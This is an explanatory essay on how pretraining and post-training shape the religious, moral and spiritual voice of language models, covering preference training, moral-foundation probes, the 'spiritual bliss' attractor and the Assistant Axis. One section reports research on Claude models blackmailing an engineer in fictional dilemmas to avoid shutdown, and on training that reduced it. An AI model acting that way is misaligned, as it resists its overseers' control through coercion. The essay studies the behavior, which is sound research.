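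Scoring every document is impractical. Kowal and colleagues report that ordinary influence functions take about 19 minutes per 1,000 examples. At that speed, scoring the 3.1 billion pretraining documents of OLMo 2 would take more than a century, while scoring a sample of 1,000 documents from each of the 576 cells would take about eight days. Pretraining documents are often longer than the chat examples in that test, so the actual times would be higher, but using more processors would reduce them.

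Researchers would also have to decide how to combine the scores. A cell's average score measures how much a typical document in it matters, which is similar to lift. Multiplying that average by the cell's share of the corpus gives a rough total. If sermons had an average influence of 3 and made up 0.3% of the corpus, their total would be 0.9. Advice with an average of 1 and a share of 1.4% would total 1.4, so it would matter more overall despite its weaker effect per document.

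Such totals are only approximate. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the scores of individual documents do not add up to the effect of a group, and that a broad category can hide opposite effects. If the training data contains ten thousand similar sermons, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, but removing all of them might change a lot. A cell for religious blogs could average zero because devout posts and posts by people who have left their church have opposite effects.

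An experiment on toxic language shows that scoring whole documents by their influence can be badly misleading. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by 10% at most. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse in general. Common function words and stray tokens in harmless text had inflated many of the scores. When the researchers instead discouraged the model from learning certain short stretches of text, about 2% of the tokens, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. The preaching in a sermon may likewise be concentrated in a few sentences among anecdotes and parish notices, so scoring passages would probably work better than scoring whole documents.

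An experimenter would still need to test a map of influence by retraining. They could train one model without the cells that scored highest for religious replies and another without the same amount of randomly chosen text. If the two models gave equally secular advice about the brother's loan, the map would be wrong about the source of the religious voice. Even a small, well-chosen set of documents can have a detectable effect. *Small edits, large models* (2026) found that as few as 125 edits to Wikipedia by campaigners measurably changed how a model handled the topics the edits covered.

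## What post-training changes in the inherited voice

A base model may continue a question about a brother's debt in the voice of a preacher, an advice columnist or an angry relative, while the assistant built from it answers in much the same voice every time. Post-training makes this change with far less text than pretraining uses.

### Adding, selecting and suppressing

Post-training can add a stance that the base model rarely expressed. It can select one of the stances the base model already had and make it the usual answer. It can also suppress one stance without changing the balance among the others. The invented figures below show how each change might affect answers about the brother.

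| Kind of answer | Base model | After adding | After selecting | After suppressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 8% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Therapeutic | 52% | 36% | 94% | 57% |
| Scolding | 40% | 28% | 5% | 43% |
| A new stance from the developer | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Religious answers become rarer in all three cases, so a drop in mentions of religion isn't enough to identify which change took place. The other rows distinguish the cases. Suppressing religious answers leaves the ratio of therapeutic to scolding answers at 1.3, as in the base model, while selecting the therapeutic voice raises it to about 19.

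Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example conversations. This raises the probability of each example reply, token by token, just as pretraining does with web text. The model can learn a new position if the replies state it consistently, and a familiar voice becomes more likely if all the replies use it. Because probabilities must add up to 100%, kinds of reply missing from the examples tend to become less likely, even though nobody marked them as wrong.

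Preference training uses pairs of replies, one of which a rater preferred. In a common version, the model earns a reward for the kind of reply that raters like and pays a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The best trade-off between the two has an exact form:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 8% of the old model's answers were religious, secular answers earn one more point of reward, and β is 0.5. The odds of a religious answer then fall by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and 8% becomes 1.2%. If religious answers earned the extra point instead, 8% would become 39%. A reply that had zero probability in the old model stays at zero whatever its reward, so this kind of preference training is good at selecting and suppressing replies the old model could already give, but poor at adding new ones.

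Developers also use these methods to teach the model written principles. People or other models can use the principles to rate or rewrite the model's replies. Developers can also train the model on documents about the principles, which is the most direct way to add something new.

### Moral structure in the base model

If post-training mostly selects and suppresses, base models should already distinguish between kinds of moral concern. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these distinctions in the internal activity of seven pairs of base and post-trained models. The models come from four families (Llama, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3) and have 7 to 70 billion parameters.

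The team used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They measured each one as follows:

1. They collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios per foundation, such as a man snickering at a cancer patient's bald head, and about 200 more that break only a social convention.
2. They ran each scenario through the model and recorded the activity at its last token, at every layer.
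3. They subtracted the average activity for the comparison scenarios from the average for the foundation. The result, scaled to length 1, is the foundation's direction at that layer.
4. They ran Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation through the model, and scored how far each post's activity pointed along the direction.

If the direction captures the concept, posts about care should score higher on the care direction than the comparison texts do. To compare models with different internal scales, the team calculated:

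separation = W₁ / pooled standard deviation

The Wasserstein distance (W₁) is the average distance that one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's. All 35 combinations of base model and moral foundation showed some separation, with W₁ ranging from 0.16 to 0.71. The separation was clearest for authority and least clear for loyalty.

Yu and colleagues describe the foundations as highly separable, which overstates the result. The base models clearly have some moral structure, but the scores for moral and comparison texts overlap heavily. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a separation of 0.71 means that a randomly chosen moral text outscores a comparison text about 69% of the time. At a separation of 0.16, this falls to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

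Post-training changed this structure differently in each model family. It increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B, but reduced all five separations in Qwen2.5-7B. It also made the directions more consistent in the Llama models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, moral texts scored lower than the comparison texts, the reverse of what the direction should produce, in 33% of layers before post-training and 4% after. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training selectively rewires moral structure learned in pretraining rather than creating it.

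The increases are better evidence of rewiring than the decreases, because the measurement favors the base model. The team measured each change at the layer where the base model had separated the texts best. The base model's score at that layer may be partly luck, and post-training may have moved the structure to another layer rather than weakened it.

Some base models, such as Olmo 3's, have already trained on assistant replies, so what a model learns in pretraining doesn't necessarily come from human writing. The seven pairs show that the structure exists before the official post-training stage, but not whether it came from sermons, novels or chatbot transcripts.

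### From geometry to behavior

A direction for sanctity in a model's activations shows that the model distinguishes desecration from bad manners. The model may still not disapprove of desecration, since a satirist needs the same distinction as a priest, and it may not use the distinction when someone asks about a loan.

Yu and colleagues tested part of this link by adding each direction to the model's activity while it answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 cases, the ratings for the matching foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount added. The directions can therefore affect a model's questionnaire answers. The test does not show how active they are when nothing is added, and the team did not measure the effects on ordinary conversation.

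The same test shows that post-training doesn't affect all models in the same way. It made the Qwen models two to four times harder to push, but it made Llama-3.1-8B about three times easier to push and Mistral-7B about twenty times easier.

Sanctity is the foundation closest to religion, but it also covers bodily purity. The team broke the models' activity into narrower features and found some that matched sanctity. In the post-trained Llama, one of these responded to praise of pious women such as St. Matilda, and another to text about immunity and disease. In the base Llama, one responded to advertisements for teaching children the Bible. A change in the sanctity direction may therefore be unrelated to religious voice, and the only way to tell whether that voice changed is to examine the models' answers.

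### Early comparisons of answers

In 2021, OpenAI's GPT-3 models were mostly base models, and researchers were still learning how much text it took to change their tone. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) used just 80 questions with carefully written answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions covered broad topics such as history and science, and ten targeted subjects on which the models had done badly. For example, the writer answering "What makes a person beautiful?" explained that standards differ between people and cultures.

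People who didn't know which model had written each answer rated the retrained models closer to the intended values, and the effect was strongest in the largest models. A control model trained on passages from books and Wikipedia improved less on toxicity, so well-written training text alone doesn't explain the change.

Solaiman and Dennison also had the models complete prompts about religious groups and looked at the most common descriptive word in the completions. For Muslims, the largest base model's top word was "Brotherhood", a reference to Islamism, while the retrained model's was "Heterosexual". For Jewish people, base models produced derogatory words and "Holocaust", while the retrained models produced "Intelligence". Some of the smaller retrained models still associated Muslims with terrorism.

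GPT-3 can hardly have learned much about Islam or Judaism from eighty answers totaling at most 27,000 words. The training more likely changed which of its existing associations ranked highest. Weakening one association also strengthened others that nobody had chosen, including new stereotypes. A single top word is weak evidence, though, because it doesn't show how the rest of the distribution changed.

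Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys. For each question, they scored how closely a model's probabilities matched a group's answers:

alignment = 1 − (Wasserstein distance / (number of answers − 1))

The distance measure treats "a great deal" as closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". The base models' answers were most like those of Protestants, Roman Catholics, moderates and people on lower incomes. The answers from OpenAI's post-trained models were most like those of people who are liberal, well educated and well paid, and who are either not religious or belong to a religion other than Buddhism, Islam or Hinduism. AI21's post-trained model stayed close to the base models. All nine models poorly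 matched Mormons and people who often attend religious services.

This looks like a shift from a Christian voice to a secular one, but the scores by political group suggest a different explanation.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
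| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

Post-training moved the model further from every group, including liberals. It resembles liberals most because its match with them fell least. Much of the drop comes from certainty, since text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. If a group splits evenly over four answers, a model that does the same scores 1 against that group, while a model that always picks the first answer scores 0.5, whatever that answer says. Post-training seems to have narrowed the model's answers by selecting the most common view within one part of the public.

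The resemblance to Protestants and Catholics is weak evidence of an inherited Christian voice. The two groups make up much of the US population, so their answers are often close to the national average, and a base model that spreads its probability widely tends to match a group near that average. On questions about religion, text-davinci-003 and its predecessor gave answers closer to those of conservatives. OpenAI's published descriptions of its models were also incomplete, so davinci and text-davinci-003 may differ in more than post-training.

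### Which stage sets a model's stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of four small Llama and Qwen models throughout post-training to separate the effects of its stages. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Its labels agreed with the researchers' on 92% of a sample of 100.

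Training on example conversations changed these stances quickly. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat's ChatGPT conversations raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and replies, made it hardly any more neutral but raised its probability of supporting immigration by 0.15.

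The models copied the stances in their training examples. On these topics, 72.3% of WildChat replies were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca replies were supportive. Nobody assembled either dataset to teach views on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues trace WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote the replies and tended to avoid taking sides. A restrained, secular tone could spread from one model to another in the same way, without any developer choosing it.

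Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training with two popular datasets and three algorithms, which made smaller and less predictable changes than the WildChat examples did. They report "minimal to no" change, which is too strong for some of their results. For climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by up to 0.27, more than Alpaca's effect on answers about immigration. Across the three topics they tabulate, all three algorithms made the models less neutral, by 0.05 to 0.24.

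The preference data explains much of this. In one of the algorithms, direct preference optimization (DPO), training lowers this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(new / old probability of the preferred reply) − log(new / old probability of the rejected reply)])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. If both replies take the same side on immigration, the model can lower the loss by learning how they differ in length or tone, so training does little to change its position. The two replies in the standard datasets usually took similar positions.

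To test this explanation, the team generated opposing replies to 9,453 prompts. Support for immigration in Llama-3-3B rose by 0.53 when DPO rewarded it, but the model moved only partway toward opposition when DPO rewarded that instead. Another algorithm, which penalizes movement away from the starting model, changed almost nothing in either direction.

For religious voice, this suggests that raters can't restore what the example conversations leave out. If both replies to a grieving user recommend therapy, the model learns nothing about prayer from the rater's choice between them. But the 11 topics were public controversies rather than private troubles, and the study deliberately excluded the effects of pretraining. A frontier company's post-training is also far larger and more varied than either example dataset.

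### A preference for doing nothing

A model can also acquire a moral habit that no list of religious or secular words would detect. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that language models endorsed doing nothing in moral dilemmas more often than people did. Most models also leaned toward answering "no", however the question was worded. Such a model might answer "no" to both "Should I lend my brother money again?" and "Should I refuse to lend my brother money again?", giving the same person opposite advice.

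The biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. To find their source, the team compared three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chat version had both biases, while the base model and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. Centaur's results show that further training alone doesn't produce the biases. The likely cause is training a model to behave like a good chatbot.

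That is good evidence that post-training adds a moral tendency, or at least makes a faint one strong. But it comes from one model family. A base model may also answer such questions erratically, and averaging erratic answers can hide a bias.

Other biases may originate in pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used a two-step experiment to separate the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning and chance on cognitive biases. It concluded that the biases originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning then modifies them. Habits may differ in origin, so a result about caution can't simply be extended to religion.

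### Advice, documents and stories

Anthropic has experimented more directly with moral text in post-training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists a similar temptation, which lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's replies also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

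In one dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of it matched the best result from about 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the test. This depended on having Claude rewrite each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, close to where it had started.

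The team also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems. Training on both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reward training. Many of the stories depict an AI with good "mental health", meaning that it sets healthy boundaries, manages self-criticism and stays calm in hard conversations.

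The advice dataset is less than a two-thousandth the size of the personal advice estimated to be in 500 billion tokens of filtered web text, yet it changed the model's behavior in situations it did not cover. The stories present a therapeutic ideal as part of the AI's own character, and an assistant that learns to set boundaries for itself might also recommend them to a user with a demanding brother. Kutasov and colleagues measured blackmail, sabotage and similar misconduct, but did not test whether the training changed the tone or content of everyday advice.

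Their explanation of the original problem fits the idea of selection. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on expectations from pretraining, including those from science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that post-training had tied good conduct to one character, and that the model could still play others.

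In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote for another team at Anthropic that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This partly agrees with Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that training directly on test-like dilemmas failed to improve separate audits. They present training on advice, documents and stories as the exceptions, but their successes were on a limited set of tests, and Lindsey's assessment came seven months later.

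Results from other developers are mixed too. Tice and colleagues found that the effects of stories about AI behavior lasted through post-training, but OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that such effects tended to disappear after training in reasoning. A developer who wrote a careful policy on religion and trained a model on it could not assume that the model would follow the policy when asked about a brother's debt.

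### What developers write down

The two best-known sets of principles both call for restraint on contested questions, but for different reasons. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues such as abortion. It may decline to share a view while admitting that it has one. It should also be a presence that people of many religions and worldviews would have reason to welcome, and it may explain a religious teaching in the believers' own terms without endorsing it.

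OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec tells the model to assume an objective point of view. On moral questions, the model should generally describe laws, social norms and differing cultural perspectives without taking a side, but it should call clear violations of human rights wrong. The Model Spec also discourages unrequested moralizing.

Both sets of rules deal mainly with questions on which people openly disagree, such as abortion. A user who asks how to forgive an unfaithful husband hasn't raised such a question, although religious teaching on it is extensive. As Wingate and colleagues noted, neither company's rules contain much about religion, so the model has little guidance on whether to bring it up. It probably learns when to do so from the example conversations. If the people or models who write the replies treat religion as divisive, they will leave it out, and the assistant will learn to do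 the same.

Solaiman and Dennison were unusually open about their choice of target values. They wrote that the values came from a US perspective, shaped by US law and industry priorities, and that no single organization should decide how models everywhere behave.

### Two readings of a secular default

On one reading, leaving religion out is the fairest policy, because an assistant usually doesn't know what a user believes. Recommending prayer to everyone would favor believers, and recommending one church would favor its members, while omitting all faiths treats them alike. A believer who wants religious advice can get it by adding a few words to the question. The argument is stronger because more than a billion people use AI, so even a slight push toward one religion could affect many of them.

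On the other reading, the omission is itself a stance. Advice has to rank some goods above others. Telling someone to set boundaries with a brother at least partly puts the user's well-being above a duty to family, and many religious traditions and secular families would rank them the other way. That ranking remains when the religious words are removed. The omission also affects users unequally, since an atheist may lose nothing while a Catholic loses the suggestion to see a priest.

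The comparison with a judge supports the first reading less than it appears to. A judge avoids religious reasons partly because a ruling binds people who don't share them, whereas users can ignore advice about a loan. A counselor or a hospital chaplain is a closer comparison, and either might first ask what the person believes. Asking treats faiths equally without assuming that the user has none.

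How the default arose doesn't settle which reading is right. If assistants copied their restraint from GPT-3.5's replies, nobody designed it as a fair compromise, but an accidental policy can still be fair. Their behavior is better evidence. In the AllFaith conversion test, assistants were not neutral among faiths once a user raised the subject, so silence about religion hides their preferences without removing them.

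Researchers could test whether the everyday advice is neutral by showing the same secular reply about the brother to devout and non-religious people and asking whether it gives the right weight to family duty, forgiveness and self-protection. If both groups found the weighting acceptable, the absence of religious words would matter little. But if devout readers consistently found that it undervalued duty or forgiveness, the reply would favor one outlook, even though it never mentioned religion.

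## When religious or spiritual language returns after post-training

An assistant will rarely mention religion when it answers a single everyday question, such as one about a brother's debt. These answers cannot show whether post-training removed a religious voice or only made it less likely, because a voice that appears once in a thousand replies is easy to miss. Unusual conditions are more informative. Spiritual language has returned in post-trained assistants when two copies of a model talked at length, when researchers altered a model's internal activity, and when a prompt gave the model a role or an outlook.

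### Two copies of Claude in conversation

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, its May 2025 report on testing the model. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own nature. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in a spiritual or poetic style. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or near-empty messages to represent silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to settle into, and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

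People often misquote how many conversations reach the "spiritual bliss" state. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, for example, puts the share at about 100%. Anthropic's 90% to 100% figure is for talk about consciousness, and for spiritual themes it says only "most". Its counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns each show the difference more clearly.

| Word or emoji | Conversations that contain it | Average uses per conversation |
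|---|---|---|
| "consciousness" | 100% | 95.7 |
| "dance" | 99% | 60.0 |
| "eternal" | 99.5% | 53.8 |
| "love" | 95% | 52.8 |
| Folded hands | 42.5% | 13.1 |
| Om symbol | 32% | 10.6 |
| Spiral | 16.5% | 15.0 |

The word "consciousness" isn't necessarily a sign of spiritual language, since two philosophers of mind would also use it often. The om symbol, which is sacred in several Indian religions, is a more specific sign, and it appeared in about a third of the conversations. The averages can also mislead, because one conversation contained 2,725 spirals, roughly nine tenths of all the spirals in the 200 conversations.

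This voice has little in common with a sermon. The copies drew on Buddhism and other Eastern traditions but almost never mentioned a supernatural being. The case shows that a spiritual voice can appear after post-training without anyone asking for it, but not that the voice of the preachers in the corpus survived.

When the copies could end the conversation, they ended it after about seven turns, before it turned spiritual. But Claude also entered the spiritual state even in automated tests that gave it specific tasks, some of them harmful. This happened within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. One of them began with plans for a criminal network and ended with Zen phrases about a "gateless gate".

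### Whether later models do the same

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 reports that spiritual declarations were rare in its 1,160 simulated conversations, with no clear change from Opus 4. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports fewer "spiritual behaviors", such as unprompted prayers and mantras, than in earlier models. Sonnet 4.5 was also less emotional in general, and Anthropic says part of that change was accidental.

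In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that it did not observe the bliss state in Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 or Opus 4.5. However, a footnote describes two changes to the testing tool that weaken the comparison with earlier results. The tool previously ran every conversation for a fixed number of turns, which left space to fill once the topic was exhausted. Now the auditor, the model that plays the user, decides when to stop, and it is also less inclined to reflect positive feelings back. Anthropic expects both changes to lower the spiritual scores of all models, although it also ran some separate experiments to look for attractor states.

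An outside team has since found the state in one of those three models. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages. Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the state in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not.

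The disagreement over Sonnet 4.5 probably comes from the method. Lopez-Sola and colleagues fixed the length of the conversations and told the models that they were AI agents with "complete freedom". A judge model sorted each conversation into one of six phases and the last two, spiritual convergence and "symbolic compression", counted as bliss, so a long goodbye that shrank to emoji might have counted too. Still, the result makes it hard to say that Anthropic's later training removed the behavior from Sonnet 4.5.

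The content of these conversations seems to have changed in newer Claude models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside summary of the system card for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic ran 200 such conversations per model. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%). The most common topic was "performativity" for Opus 4.6 and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5. *Impressions*, from the same summary, reports that 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in circular talk about being unable to end the conversation.

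### Contemplative text, a warm character or feedback

The model must have learned the vocabulary of this voice from contemplative writing in its corpus, since a model trained without Zen texts could hardly produce their stock phrases. But this doesn't explain why the phrases appear when two chatbots are left to talk to each other. *The Emergent Wisdom of Persistent Artificial Intelligence* argues that mystical text makes up under 1% of corpora, and treats the behavior as emerging without training for it. That small share doesn't rule out the corpus as the cause, because how much a genre influences an answer depends on how well it fits the conversation so far, and an exchange between two chatbots about awareness and gratitude may fit contemplative writing very well. Finding such text in the corpus also doesn't establish that it caused the behavior.

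The kind of spiritual language is a better clue than its share. Religious text on the English web is presumably mostly Christian, so a model that simply fell back on its most common religious text should have talked about God, but Claude almost never did.

Transcripts of the Opus 4 conversations have circulated since May 2025, so the pretraining data of later models may include text saying that two AIs left to talk to each other become mystical. That could account for some of the results from Gemini and DeepSeek.

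Another explanation is the character that post-training gives the model. Anthropic describes the Opus 4 conversations as uniformly warm, curious and contemplative, and two models with that character might drift into spirituality when two blunt models would not. Haiku 4.5 fits this account. Anthropic trained it to push back on users, sometimes to the point of harshness, and it did not enter the bliss state in either team's tests. The models may also differ in size and pretraining data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

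The character can't be unique to Anthropic's models, because models from three other developers behave the same way. A shared leaning is plausible, since all eight models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues surveyed chose a state that transcends the ego as the highest form of consciousness, without any special prompt. But the researchers point out that these models share training data and methods, and some may have learned from others' outputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated systems.

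The feedback explanation needs only a slight leaning. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander compares the conversations to a game in which an AI redraws its own picture again and again until a small bias becomes a caricature. A simple model of the idea treats each reply as repeating a fraction *r* of the spirituality in the message before it and adding a small amount *b*:

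next level = *r* × current level + *b*

If *r* is below 1, the level settles at *b* / (1 − *r*). If *b* is 1 point on a scale of 100 and *r* is 0.5, the conversation settles at 2, and nobody would notice. If *r* is 0.95, it settles at 20, reaching 6 after seven replies and 19 after sixty. So a speaker that mirrors its partner closely can make the same faint leaning obvious, though it is barely noticeable if the conversation stops early.

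The early exits and Anthropic's remarks about fixed lengths and positive auditors fit this account. A second speaker may not be necessary, because a model's own earlier words are also part of its input. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that models from several families reported subjective experience when prompted, with no second speaker, to keep attending to their own processing. However, the study did not measure spiritual language.

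Feedback doesn't explain why the leaning is spiritual. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports that several models, each run for 30 turns from five different openings, had their own recurring endings. One moved from concrete topics to "techno-spiritual jazz" and then to an endless farewell, while another exchange got stuck on lines about gyms and grades. Mythos Preview's circular talk about endings looks like the same process with different content. Most likely, the corpus supplies the language, post-training supplies the leaning, and repetition amplifies that leaning.

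*The Bliss Attractor as Entropy Minimum* argues instead that human inquiry conventionally stops at spiritual silence, so a conversation with nothing left to say ends there too. If so, the text should become steadily more predictable. Ordinary repetition would have the same effect, so greater predictability alone can't distinguish this explanation from feedback.

Other experiments could show how much each factor matters.

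| Experiment | If the corpus matters most | If the trained character matters most | If feedback matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two base models continue a conversation between two AIs | Spiritual language is common | It is rare | The text falls into some loop, not always a spiritual one |
| Post-training makes one copy of a base model warm and another blunt | Both become spiritual | Only the warm one does | The one that mirrors its partner more drifts further |
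| The partner gives flat, practical replies | Spiritual language still appears | It still appears, in a warm tone | It mostly disappears |
| Pretraining leaves out contemplative text | It mostly disappears | The warmth finds other words | The drift remains, with other content |

Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran their conversations only with finished assistants, so they did not make the most informative comparison, which is with base models. The base models should have a training cutoff before May 2025, so that their training data can't include descriptions of the phenomenon.

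### The Assistant Axis

Evidence from inside models suggests that post-training favors a professional voice over a spiritual one. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They looked for a direction in each model's activity that separates its usual assistant character from other characters:

1. They drew up 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, with five instructions for each.
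2. Each model answered 240 questions under every instruction, giving 1,200 answers per role. It also answered them as its ordinary self.
3. A judge model discarded answers that did not express the role.
4. The team averaged the model's activity over the remaining answers to get one vector for each role.
5. They subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the average for the ordinary assistant. The result is the Assistant Axis.

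The axis lies close to the direction along which the roles differ most. Consultants, evaluators and reviewers are at the assistant's end, and ghosts, bards and hermits are at the other, along with a prophet in Gemma.

To test whether the axis is meaningful before post-training, the team added it to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, as they completed openings such as "My job is to". The models then described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and similar helpers. Completions about a spiritual or religious purpose became significantly rarer in both.

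This is the most direct evidence that the assistant character draws on some voices from pretraining at the expense of religious ones. It is less clear that the axis suppresses religion itself. A completion about being a therapist usually isn't also about being a pastor, so religious completions may have become rarer only because completions about helping roles became more common. In that case, the axis would be selecting a helping voice rather than suppressing a religious one. The religious roles the paper names are also mostly dramatic ones, such as prophets, pilgrims and zealots, and a hospital chaplain might be much closer to the counselors on the axis.

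Pushing the finished assistants away from their usual character had the opposite effect. After a slight push, they more readily claimed to be whatever the prompt named. After an extreme push, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose, while Qwen more often invented a human life, although in one reply it claimed to "pray to the god of the code". So the models could still produce mystical language after post-training. However, extreme pushes can damage a model's writing, and a judge might mistake some of that damage for mysticism.

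Conversation alone can move a model along the axis. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, for up to 15 turns. The assistants stayed near their usual character when coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Users caused the drift by disclosing emotional pain, demanding that the model describe its inner experience, or asking for writing in a particular voice.

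The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. This supports the feedback account of the Claude conversations, because when two copies talk, each replies to a partner that may already have drifted.

The finding also points to a gap in the tests of default voice, since AllFaith uses each everyday question only once, in a new conversation. After someone has talked to an assistant about a dead parent for an hour, its voice may be different, and possibly more spiritual. This is a guess, because Lu and colleagues measured position on the axis and harmful replies, not mentions of religion.

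They did find a way to stop the drift. Activation capping sets a floor τ under the model's position on the axis:

new activity = *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the model's activity and *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1. If the floor is 5 and the position is 7, nothing changes. If the position falls to 2, the formula adds 3 units along the axis to bring it back to 5. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's growing belief that the model was becoming conscious, but with capping it hedged and steered the user toward healthier behavior. If two copies of a model reach the bliss state, capping both would test whether they get there by leaving the assistant character. If they still reached it, the spirituality would have to be part of that character.

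### Role prompts and fine-tuning

A short prompt can also change the outlook an assistant expresses. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models a questionnaire on 42 philosophical subjects. Adding "You are a philosopher" moved their answers toward the view that reality is spiritual. A 171-word prompt on mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care, which members of the team had earlier proposed as a way to make AI safer, changed more than half of the positions. For example, the models more often agreed that nature is conscious.

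These results are questionnaire answers, not devotional writing, and some of the shifts have nothing to do with devotion. On a second questionnaire, the models rated the world as more alive and intentional after the contemplative prompt, but also after one that cast them as a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. A prompt that describes an outlook is also an instruction to express it, so a model that complies shows that it can still express that outlook. In the Claude conversations, spiritual language appeared without any such instruction.

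The same study compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B on that second questionnaire. The base model's scores for believing that the world is alive, safe and good fell within the human range, and the post-trained model scored significantly lower on all three. The researchers suggest that training against harm may make a model's view of the world more negative. But the base model's scores are weak evidence of an inherited outlook, because random answers would average 2.5 on the 0-to-5 scale, which is inside the usual human range for "alive" and "safe" and only slightly below it for "good".

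Nobody appears to have fine-tuned an assistant on a small set of prayers or sermons and then measured how its everyday advice changed. Such an experiment could show whether a devotional voice survives post-training. It would compare two assistants with the same post-training, one of them built on a base model that never saw devotional text. If the ordinary assistant picked up the voice from a few dozen examples while the other needed thousands, post-training would have left the voice in place. If both needed the same number, the fine-tuning would be teaching the voice from scratch.
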